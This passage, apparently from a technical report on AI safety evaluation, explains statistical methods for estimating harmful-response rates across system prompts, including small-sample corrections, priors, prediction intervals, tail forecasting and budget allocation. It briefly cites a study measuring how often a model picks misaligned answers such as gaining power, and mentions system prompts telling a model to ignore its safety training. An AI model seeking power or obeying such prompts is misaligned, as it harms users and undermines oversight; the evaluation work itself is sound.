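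The simplest correction is a t-based interval. For J system prompts, the evaluator multiplies the variance by J/(J − 1) and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.78 for five system prompts and 2.09 for 20. In the running example, the 95% interval for the mean changes only slightly, from 2.2%–5.8% to 2.1%–5.9%. With five system prompts and 50 responses under each, the t-based interval would run from −1% to 9%. The negative limit is a sign that symmetric intervals suit rare outcomes poorly.

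In simulations with ten clusters, using a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom lowered the false-positive rate of the ordinary clustered test from 12.9% to 8.2%, which was still too high. Combining the t distribution with CR3, which estimates the variance by leaving out one cluster at a time, lowered the rate to 5.4%.

The CR2 correction falls between the ordinary small-sample factor and CR3 in size. It rescales the residuals in each cluster so that the variance estimate is exactly unbiased under an assumed "working" model of the errors, and it calculates the degrees of freedom from the layout of the data. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) extends CR2 to a wider range of regression models and reports that it greatly reduces the bias even when the working model is wrong.

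For a simple mean, CR2 gives the same result as the t-based interval when the number of responses per system prompt is equal, but a different one when it is unequal. In the earlier case where one system prompt received more than half of the 1,000 requests, CR2 with a working model of independent errors gives about 3.3 degrees of freedom instead of 19, so the multiplier is about 3.0.

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with a simulated one. To test whether the population mean could be some value m, the evaluator subtracts m from every score and flips a coin for each system prompt. If the coin lands tails, the evaluator reverses the sign of every deviation under that system prompt. The evaluator then divides the new mean deviation by its clustered standard error, and repeats the process for many sets of coin flips. If the ratio from the real data is extreme compared with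 the simulated ones, the evaluator rejects m. The confidence interval contains every value of m that the test does not reject.

With five system prompts, there are only 32 sets of coin flips, and each has a mirror image with an equally extreme ratio. A two-sided test that uses all 32 therefore can't give a p-value below 1/16, so it can never reject a null hypothesis at the 5% level. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) cites work in which multipliers with six possible values, instead of only +1 and −1, improved the results for 12 or fewer clusters.

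Reversing signs also assumes that deviations are symmetric around the mean. Harm rates near zero aren't symmetric, because a few permissive system prompts can be far above the mean but none can be far below it. Cameron and colleagues drew their random effects from normal distributions, so their results may be too favourable for safety data. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that, with few clusters, the method appears to need rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters are. Variants described in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) work better when clusters differ in size.

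Pesaran and Xie compared several of these methods with their new bias correction and found that none was best in every simulation. With 20 system prompts and equal numbers of responses, the t-based interval is a reasonable default. With five prompts, the choice of correction matters more, but no correction can reveal a permissive system prompt that was not sampled.

### Tests of Bayesian hierarchical models

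*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), tested intervals on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. Each simulated model had an overall success rate θ, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and a concentration d, drawn from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. Each cluster's own success rate came from a beta distribution with mean θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

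A large d makes the clusters alike. Bowyer and colleagues used 100 values of θ and generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true θ.

Intervals that ignored the clusters, including the Wilson interval, which had worked well for independent questions, had the wrong coverage. Miller's clustered standard error also failed with small samples. Only the interval from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. It allows for uncertainty about the spread and can't extend below 0 or above 1.

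Bowyer and colleagues simulated the data from the same model and priors that they then fitted, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Coverage also stayed close to the target when they drew θ from other distributions or fixed its value. But cluster rates still came from a beta distribution and d from Gamma(1, 1), so the tests don't show how the model would perform if a few clusters were far more permissive than the rest.

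That prior for d would be a poor choice for the running example. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(d + 1), and its median under the prior is 0.59, compared with 0.023 in the example. Matching the example would take a d of about 42, and the prior probability of a value that high is less than one in a billion billion. The published code draws 10,000 values from the prior and reweights them to fit the data. Those draws will rarely include a d above 12, and even a d of 12 implies a spread of more than 5 percentage points at a mean of 4%. An evaluator who ran the code unchanged would overestimate the spread and get too wide an interval for the mean.

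Bowyer and colleagues didn't test CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap on the clustered data. Their results are good evidence against using an uncorrected clustered interval on a small sample, but they don't show that Bayesian models outperform corrected intervals.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four approaches on actual results from question-answering benchmarks and one test of AI agents. The approaches were simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and Bayesian hierarchical models implemented in HiBayES.

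The two methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased performance estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

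Priors and partial pooling keep an estimate stable when data are scarce. This is useful to a developer that can run only a small test, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate.

### Two priors on the same data

The argument for an informative prior is that evaluators usually know something about the spread before they test. A standard deviation of 30 percentage points around a mean harm rate of 4% would be implausible, and earlier evaluations may further narrow the range of plausible spreads. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a beta-binomial model, in which prior information about performance reduces the extra variability from a task with few questions.

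With only five system prompts, the estimated spread may depend mostly on the prior. The five counts used above (1, 2, 1, 4 and 2 harmful responses, each out of 50) can illustrate how much the prior matters. Suppose two evaluators both use a half-normal prior for τ, which is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. One expects system prompts to differ little and sets the prior's scale to 1 percentage point, while the other expects large differences and sets it to 5. The next table combines each prior with the likelihood R, assuming a mean of 4%.

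| | Narrow prior: before data | Narrow prior: after data | Wide prior: before data | Wide prior: after data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of τ | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Value that τ has a 95% chance of being below | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 9.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Probability that τ exceeds 3 points | 0.3% | 0.1% | 55% | 18% |

The second evaluator learned from the data that very large spreads are unlikely, but the first evaluator's beliefs barely changed. The first would practically rule out the spread assumed in the running example, while the second would give roughly a one-in-six chance to a spread at least that large. The objection is therefore mostly right for five system prompts. If 20 system prompts showed the same pattern, the evaluators' medians for the spread would be about 0.5 and 0.65 points, and neither would give more than a 1% chance to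 a spread above 3 points.

Choosing a prior that looks neutral doesn't solve the problem. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) points out that researchers often assume the inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) prior is flat, though it heavily favours tiny variances. Uniform priors can produce implausibly large estimates when there are only about three groups. In simulations in *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019), the prior strongly influenced the result when differences between groups made up only 10% of the total variance. In the running example, differences between system prompts make up about 2%.

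An evaluator with five system prompts should therefore choose the prior before seeing the data, explain where it came from, and also report the results under at least one other prior. If two defensible priors lead to different decisions, as they could here for a developer worried about spreads above 3 points, the evaluator needs to test more system prompts.

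## What can be said about one system prompt that was never tested?

An operator about to launch a product under a new system prompt needs a prediction interval, which uses the 20 system prompts the evaluator tested to give a range meant to contain the true harm rate of one new prompt from the same population. A 95% confidence interval instead gives a plausible range for the mean harm rate of the whole population, which in the running example is about 2.1% to 5.9%.

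In the logistic model with an intercept of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, 95% of system prompts have logits between −5.07 and −1.93 (−3.5 ± 1.96 × 0.8), which correspond to harm rates of 0.6% to 12.7%. Calculating directly in percentage points would give 4 ± 5.9, which includes negative rates and stops at 9.9%. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review of research on breathlessness, uses the same conversion from logits and does not pool results when the prediction interval is wider than 10 percentage points. By that rule, the evaluator in the running example would not report an overall mean.

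### Prediction intervals

The range of 0.6% to 12.7% treats the intercept and the standard deviation as known. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple way to allow for uncertainty in both. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, and a random-effects meta-analysis treats the studies' true effects as draws from a distribution, much as the evaluator treats system prompts. With J system prompts in place of studies, their interval is:

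estimated intercept ± t × √(σ_u² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the intercept, about 0.25 in the running example, and t comes from a t distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom. For 20 system prompts, t is 2.10, and the wider interval runs from 0.5% to 14.9%. With five system prompts and 50 responses under each, it would run from 0.2% to 37%, even if the estimates were the same. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the choice of J − 2 degrees of freedom ad hoc, so these limits are approximate.

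The next table shows how each interval changes with more data, again assuming the same estimates.

| System prompts | Responses under each | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2.1% to 5.9% | 0.5% to 14.9% |
| 20 | No limit | 2.6% to 5.4% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 3.4% to 4.6% | 0.6% to 12.8% |
| No limit | No limit | 4% exactly | 0.6% to 12.7% |

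More data from other system prompts can shrink SE to zero but not σ_u², so the prediction interval for an untested prompt stays wide. If the operator collected 50 responses to harmful requests under its own system prompt and none was harmful, the random-effects model's interval for that prompt would shrink to about 0.4% to 5%.

Higgins and colleagues use an example to show that a confidence interval for the mean effect doesn't reveal how much the effect varies between studies. They compare eight real trials of a treatment, whose results are consistent with a single common effect, with 80 invented studies whose results vary widely. Both sets have the same estimated mean and standard error, so a doctor who saw only the confidence interval could not tell that the treatment in the invented studies helps some groups of patients and harms others.

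They also analysed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The mean deficit was clearly above zero, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval for the true effect in a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74. Because that range just includes zero, they could be less confident of a deficit in the next study than in the average.

The 95% attached to a prediction interval is an average over many repetitions of the whole study, and any single interval may cover much more or less of the population. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to test all the non-Bayesian methods they could find. A parametric bootstrap kept its average coverage close to 95% even with very few studies. But in a simulation with five studies that differed considerably,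 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

Prediction intervals from the method of Higgins and colleagues often covered less than 95% of the true effects on average. In a simulation with 30 studies that differed little, many of the intervals covered only about 40%. This happened when the estimated variance between studies was zero, because the prediction interval is then hardly wider than the confidence interval. An evaluator whose software estimates a between-prompt variance of zero would have the same problem and should not give an operator the resulting interval.

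### The share of system prompts above a limit

A developer that reviews every deployment with a harm rate above 10% can estimate the share it will review. A rate of 10% has a logit of −2.20, which is 1.63 standard deviations above the intercept. Under a normal distribution, 5.2% of deployments would be above that point.

This share is very uncertain because it is estimated from only 20 system prompts. In the previous section, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true rates ran from 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. If the mean stays at about 4%, the share of system prompts with true rates above 10% is about 0.2% at the lower end of that interval and 9% at the upper end. A developer with 1,000 operators could therefore have anywhere from 2 to 90 deployments to review.

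Counting the tested system prompts with measured rates above the limit can overstate how many have true rates above it, because chance spreads the measured rates more widely than the true ones. In the running example, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with 3 for the true rates. In the logistic model, about 5% of system prompts have a true harm rate of 10% or more, but about 10% would have a measured rate that high. With only 10 responses under each system prompt, one harmful response gives a measured rate of 10%, and 30% of system prompts would have a measured rate at least that high. Higgins and colleagues warn against predicting new effects from a histogram of observed ones for this reason.

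Counting the partially pooled estimates has the opposite problem, because they vary too little as a group. Partial pooling multiplies each deviation from the mean by B, which is 0.55 here, so the estimates have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. They are still good guesses for individual system prompts.

*Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses*, which describes methods for a study of wellbeing across countries, uses a compromise to estimate the share of countries with effects beyond a threshold. The formula multiplies each deviation by the square root of B:

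calibrated rate = μ + √B × (measured rate − μ)

In the running example, √B is 0.74 and the calibrated rates have the correct standard deviation, 3 points. A system prompt needs at least 7 harmful responses in 50 for its calibrated rate to exceed 10%. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but with 20 system prompts it can only give shares in steps of 5%. The evaluator also has to estimate B, which brings in the uncertainty about the spread.

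With a mean of 4%, a standard deviation of 3 points and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the share of system prompts with a rate of 10% or more could be as low as zero, as in one of the earlier populations, or as high as 20%. The upper limit comes from the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. A population reaches it if a fifth of its system prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 2.5%.

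### PromptEval and estimating a whole distribution

PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method for estimating the distribution of a model's benchmark scores across prompt templates from a small number of responses. A template is a way of wording and formatting a benchmark question. Testing every combination of 100 templates and thousands of questions would take hundreds of thousands of responses, so PromptEval tests a small share of the combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

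The sampling rule gives each template about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of templates. PromptEval then fits a logistic model to the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i describes how well the model does with template i, and β_j describes how difficult question j is. In the simplest version, every template has its own θ_i. More complex versions calculate θ_i from features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding of its text, so that answers collected with one template also inform the estimates for similar templates. PromptEval estimates each template's score by combining the observed answers with predictions for the missing ones. Sorting the estimated scores gives the distribution and its quantiles.

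Polo and colleagues tested the method on three accuracy benchmarks, including MMLU with 100 templates and 15 open models. They could estimate quantiles across the 100 templates with about as many responses as it takes to test two templates in full. In most cases, 200 responses were enough to estimate the median, but extreme quantiles usually required more. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 percentage points apart.

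This would be harder in a safety evaluation because harmful responses are rare. With a harm rate of 4%, 200 responses contain about eight harmful ones, too few to estimate how the harm rate is distributed across 100 system prompts. A safety evaluator would also care most about the extreme quantiles, which PromptEval estimates least well.

PromptEval also works with a given pool of templates. It can predict a template's score from very few responses, but the resulting distribution of scores describes only that pool. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool becomes the main difficulty. To draw conclusions about system prompts outside the pool, the evaluator still needs a random effect such as u_s.

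Researchers have since reused the data. PromptEval analyses models and tasks one at a time, whereas *N$^2$* (2025) matches similar ones to fill in missing results. *N$^2$* recovers the distribution of scores when 30% of the entries are missing. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) ranks models with a method that can measure variability across prompts or across questions.

Other papers question how much of the variation is real or stable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of it to rigid scoring rules, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. When a language model judged the answers instead, the correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the evaluation is small. A developer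 that uses a small test to find its riskiest system prompt could easily pick the wrong one.

### When no response is harmful

Suppose the judge had labelled none of the 1,000 responses harmful. If the responses were independent, the evaluator could rule out harm rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 safe responses is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses a similar independence assumption to estimate failure rates from repeated responses to the same requests. Broadwater calls this an approximation and warns that uncertainty estimates may be optimistic if responses are correlated.

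The bound of 0.3% relies heavily on treating responses as independent, but responses under the same system prompt are correlated. Suppose most system prompts never produce harmful responses, but a share q of them is a failing kind that nearly always produces at least one harmful response in 50. The chance that 20 random system prompts include none of the failing kind is (1 − q)^20, which is 5% when q is 13.9%. The evaluator therefore can't rule out that about 14% of system prompts are the failing kind.

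The mean harm rate could then be much higher than 0.3%. The next table gives the largest share of failing system prompts that is consistent with finding none among 20 tested, and the mean harm rate at that share.

| Harm rate of the failing kind | Chance that 50 responses reveal it | Largest share at 95% confidence | Mean harm rate at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 64% | 22% | 0.4% |
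| 10% | 99% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 14% | 7% |

More responses under the same 20 system prompts would improve detection in the first two rows but could never bring the share below 14%.

A population in which one system prompt in seven fails half the time is an extreme case, and an evaluator may have reason to think it implausible. If an earlier test had shown an intraclass correlation of 0.023, and the true rates followed a beta distribution, the bound on the mean would be about 0.5%. But that bound would rely on the earlier test, because 1,000 safe responses contain no information about how harmful ones cluster. A mixed-effects model can't supply that information either, because maximum likelihood pushes the intercept towards minus infinity and a Bayesian estimate of the spread depends almost entirely on its prior.

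Clean results also don't mean that the tested system prompts have a harm rate of zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they collected one response to each, always taking the most likely next word, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses to each.

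Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such small rates with fewer responses. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, importance sampling, can estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could use it to measure very low rates under the 20 tested system prompts, but it would not reduce the 14% that comes from testing only 20 prompts.

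### The worst system prompt among many

A developer with 1,000 operators may care most about the worst deployment. Among 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In the logistic model, that gives a logit of −3.5 + 3.24 × 0.8, or −0.91, and a harm rate of about 29%. The same calculation gives about 12% for the worst of the 20 tested system prompts, so the worst deployed system prompt is likely to have a much higher harm rate than any that was tested.

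Uncertainty about the spread alone makes this figure very rough. With the same mean, the expected worst case ranges from 11% to 52% as the spread varies over the same interval of 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The figure also depends on assuming a normal distribution where the evaluator has no data. The next table compares the logistic model with two other populations. One replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, and the other is the earlier population with two kinds of system prompt.

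| Shape | Middle 95% of system prompts | Share above 10% | Harm rate that one in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on the logit scale | 0.6% to 12.7% | 5% | 26% |
| t distribution on the logit scale | 0.6% to 12.7% | 4% | 64% |
| Nine in ten at 3%, one in ten at 13% | 3% to 13% | 10% | None exceeds 13% |

The normal and t distributions give the same 95% range and nearly the same share of system prompts with rates above 10%. Testing 20 system prompts could not distinguish the two, but the rate that one system prompt in 1,000 exceeds is 26% under the normal distribution and 64% under the t distribution. A prediction interval can therefore be accurate even when the worst-case forecast is badly wrong.

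In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the upper end of the distribution instead of modelling all of it. They measure the probability p that each input produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises through the upper end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

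For example, suppose one system prompt in 100 has a harm rate above 16% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 26%. The corresponding scores are −0.61 and −0.30, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.31 to the score. One system prompt in 10,000 should then have a score above 0.01, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 37%.

In one experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and measured how likely the model was to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a method that assumed normally distributed scores. When no system prompt in the sample had a probability above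 50%, the two methods' errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

The normal method's forecasts of how many system prompts would cross the 50% line were typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000, compared with about 11 for the straight-line method. In a separate experiment on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the normal method underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, and the straight-line method did so 34% of the time. These results are a reason for caution about the 29% above, although the normal method used a different scale from the logit and the system prompts were synthetic.

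The straight-line method would not have helped in the running example. With only 20 system prompts, the ten highest scores are half the sample, too many to represent its upper end. Jones and colleagues could also read most probabilities directly from the model's output. In the running example, each harm rate is measured from 50 responses, and chance inflates the highest rates, so the line would start too high.

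Even with good measurements, the forecast can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when the upper end of the distribution curves away from the line, or when the sample lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. Their remedy, fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures follow the line, greatly reduced the forecast error in their experiments but changes the model being tested.

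A rare kind of system prompt could easily cause the same error. If one system prompt in 500 tells the model to ignore its safety training, a random sample of 20 contains none of them 96% of the time, while 1,000 deployments contain two on average. The harm rates under the other system prompts may be useless for predicting the harm rates under those two. Operators who search for unsafe wording also cause a problem, because the system prompts they find are not random draws from the population.

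## How many system prompts are needed, and how many responses under each?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many system prompts briefly or a few of them thoroughly. If the goal is to estimate the population mean and every response answers a different request, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance of the mean = τ²/J + v/(Jn)

J is the number of system prompts and n is the number of responses under each. As before, τ² is the between-prompt variance and v is the average variance of a single score under a given system prompt. In the running example, they are 9 and 375 squared percentage points. Adding system prompts reduces the contributions of both τ² and v to the variance of the estimate, but adding responses under the same system prompts reduces only the contribution of v.

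| System prompts | Responses under each | Total responses | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.91 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.038 | 0.70 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.375 | 0.65 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.29 points |

Five responses under each of 200 system prompts give a more precise mean than 500 under each of 20, with a tenth as many responses in total. The formula also sets a minimum number of system prompts for any target standard error. A standard error of 0.5 points requires at least 9/0.25, or 36, system prompts, even with unlimited responses under each.

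If new system prompts take no effort to obtain, the best way to estimate the mean is to sample one response under each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, assuming that the total number of responses is fixed and independent prompts are readily available. In the running example, one response under each of 1,000 system prompts gives a standard error of 0.62 points, only slightly lower than the 0.65 from 200 system prompts. Sampling only one response per system prompt also makes the spread impossible to estimate, because a single harmful response could come from a permissive system prompt or from chance.

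### When a new system prompt costs more than a response

System prompts are rarely free. The evaluator may have to ask an operator for permission, remove confidential details and write harmful requests that make sense for the product. Let c be the cost of adding a system prompt, measured in responses. The total cost is J(c + n), so a budget of C pays for C/(c + n) system prompts. Putting that into the variance formula gives:

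variance of the mean = (τ² + v/n)(c + n)/C = (τ²c + v + τ²n + vc/n)/C

Only the terms τ²n and vc/n in the last expression depend on n. The first rises with n and the second falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best n = √(c × v/τ²)

In the running example, v/τ² is about 42. The best number of responses per system prompt is therefore about 6 if a new system prompt uses as much of the budget as one response, and about 29 if it uses as much as 20 responses.

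The evaluator doesn't have to match this number exactly. Each design in the next table uses resources equivalent to 1,400 responses, counting each system prompt as 20 responses.

| System prompts | Responses under each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5 | 1.22 points |
| 40 | 15 | 0.92 points |
| 28 | 30 | 0.88 points |
| 20 | 50 | 0.91 points |
| 10 | 120 | 1.10 points |

Any number from 15 to 50 responses per system prompt works almost equally well. The original design of 20 system prompts with 50 responses each is close to the best use of this budget, but it would be a poor choice if system prompts were easy to produce.

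Survey statisticians have long used this formula, with v/τ² written as (1 − ICC)/ICC, to decide how many households to interview in each village. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, applied it to a 2002 survey in Laos. Adding a rural village cost about $149 and adding a household about $24, a ratio of roughly 6. With an ICC of 0.05, the best number of households per village was 11. The survey used 15, mainly for practical reasons, and was 98% as efficient as the best design. With an ICC of 0.25, the best number would have been 4, and using 15 would have been 70% as efficient.

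They warn that cost models are crude and that different survey questions have different ICCs, so no single cluster size is best for all of them. A safety test has the same problem if system prompts differ more in how often they make the model refuse harmless requests than in how often they lead to harmful answers. The evaluator then has to compromise or decide which rate matters more.

Sometimes the evaluator can't obtain more system prompts. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) considers the equivalent problem in medicine, where a rare disease may limit the number of patients. With an ICC of 0.35, taking a second measurement on every patient helps as much as adding 48% more patients. In the running example, the ICC is only 0.023, so a second response under every system prompt helps as much as adding 95% more system prompts.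 The benefit shrinks quickly as responses are added, and going from 50 responses per prompt to 100 helps only as much as adding 29% more system prompts.

### When the supply of requests is limited

The calculations so far assume a new request for every response. If experts have to write the requests, the evaluator may have only 50 and reuse them under every system prompt. The variance then has a third part, which depends on the number of different requests, R:

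variance of the mean = σ²(system prompts)/J + σ²(requests)/R + σ²(interaction and chance)/N

N is the number of filled cells in the table, with one response in each. In the crossed version of the running example, the three variances are 9, 25 and 350.

| System prompts | Different requests | Requests sent under each system prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.14 points |
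| 200 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.76 points |
| No limit | 50 | 50 | No limit | 0.71 points |
| 20 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.73 points |
| 200 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.67 points |

With 50 requests, the standard error cannot fall below 0.71 points, however many system prompts the evaluator adds. With too few requests, a test can be unable to show reliably that the mean is below a chosen limit. For example, suppose the true mean is 4% and the evaluator wants a 95% interval that lies entirely below 6%. With a fixed set of 20 requests, the chance of getting such an interval is at most about 43%, even with many more system prompts.

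The evaluator does not need to send every request under every system prompt. The design in the last row of the table sends 5 of 500 requests under each of 200 system prompts, so each request appears under two system prompts. It uses 1,000 responses and is more precise than either of the designs with 10,000. Polo and colleagues designed PromptEval for data in which fewer than 5% of the combinations of prompt and request have been evaluated.

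If the evaluator does fill the whole table, the best ratio of system prompts to requests is the ratio of their variances, here 9 to 25. For 1,000 responses, that gives about 19 system prompts and 53 requests. A full table estimates the mean less efficiently, but it suits comparisons between system prompts or between models.

### When the goal is not the mean

A developer that wants to know the spread needs more responses under each system prompt than one that wants the mean. If the true rates are roughly normal, the sampling variance of the estimated τ² is about 2(τ² + v/n)²/(J − 1). Chance variation enters this formula squared, so it does more damage than it does to the mean. Minimizing the expression for a fixed budget gives:

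best n for the spread = ½ × [a + √(a² + 8ac)], where a = v/τ²

| Goal | System prompts are free | A system prompt costs 1 response | A system prompt costs 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| Spread | 42 | 44 | 67 |

When only the total number of responses is limited, the best number of responses per system prompt for estimating the spread is the one at which the chance variance of each measured rate equals the real variance between system prompts. With 200 system prompts and 5 responses each, a design that works very well for estimating the mean, the 95% interval for the spread is about 0 to 5.3 percentage points. With 20 system prompts and 50 responses each, it is 1.4 to 5.3 points.

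An evaluator interested in a high quantile needs many system prompts and many responses under each. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the riskiest tenth of system prompts, a random sample must contain 29 system prompts. For the riskiest hundredth, it must contain 299. The evaluator also needs enough responses under each system prompt to recognize a risky one. If its true harm rate is 10%, a rate measured from 50 responses has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and one measured from 200 responses has a standard error of 2.1.

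When the goal is to estimate each system prompt's own harm rate, testing other prompts helps only through partial pooling. Measuring a harm rate near 4% with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 384 responses under that prompt. At a harm rate of 10%, it takes 900 because the variance of a single score is larger.

When system prompts differ in this way, the evaluator can need fewer responses by allocating them unequally. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a two-step version of Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling, for variations of benchmark questions. The evaluator first collects a small, equal sample for each question to estimate its standard deviation, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to the standard deviations. This gives the most precise average over a fixed set. To measure each system prompt equally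 precisely, the evaluator should instead divide the budget in proportion to the variances. A system prompt with a 10% harm rate would get 2.1 times as many responses as one with a 2% rate if allocated by standard deviation, and 4.6 times as many if allocated by variance.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, developed a method that updates the allocation as scores come in. They applied it to repeated judgments of the same response. On two datasets, it had a smaller worst-case error than an equal split of the same budget.

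Either rule can go wrong when harmful responses are rare. A system prompt with no harmful responses in the first batch has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so Neyman allocation, applied literally, would assign it no more responses. Calculating the standard deviation from the partially pooled rate avoids this. System prompts with many responses are also now riskier than average, so the evaluator has to weight them to account for this in any estimate of the mean.

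Comparisons between models can also call for more responses per prompt. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated people rating the outputs of two models under several metrics. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per test item could make the comparison more reproducible than spreading the ratings over more items. The advice to collect one response per prompt rests on a formula that applies only to a simple average. A metric that compares the models item by item may need an accurate score for each item.

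### Predicting the error before the test

To use any of these formulas, the evaluator needs values for the variances before running the test. Qiu used mathematics and coding tests to check whether a pilot can supply them. The mathematics test, GSM-Symbolic, contains school problems built from templates, each with many variants that change details such as the numbers. The templates correspond to system prompts and the variants to responses.

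Qiu drew 100 problems each time but varied the number of templates they came from. One small model answered each problem 16 times, and Qiu measured how much its average score varied across repeated draws.

| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

Using few templates makes the estimate much less precise because variants of the same template are very similar, with an ICC of about 0.74. At that level, going from 5 variants per template to 10 lowers the estimate's standard deviation by only about 2%. In the running example, responses under the same system prompt are far less similar, so concentrating them on a few prompts reduces precision much less.

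To predict the penalty, Qiu estimated the variances from templates based on 15 original questions and tested the predictions on templates based on the other 85. Across 20 ways of dividing the questions, the median predicted ratio between the standard deviations for 10 and 100 templates was 3.49, and the median measured ratio was 3.52. Predictions from a single division were wrong by up to 16%.

The textbook design effect predicted a ratio of only 2.77. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the design with 100 templates used between 35% and 75% of those available at each difficulty level, which made its score unusually stable. The correction for a limited supply multiplies the between-template variance by the share of templates left out of the sample. Evaluators can ignore it when sampling 20 system prompts from thousands. But if a developer has only 25 operators and tests 20 of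 their system prompts, the between-prompt variance in the running example shrinks by four-fifths and the standard error of the mean falls from 0.91 to 0.68 points.

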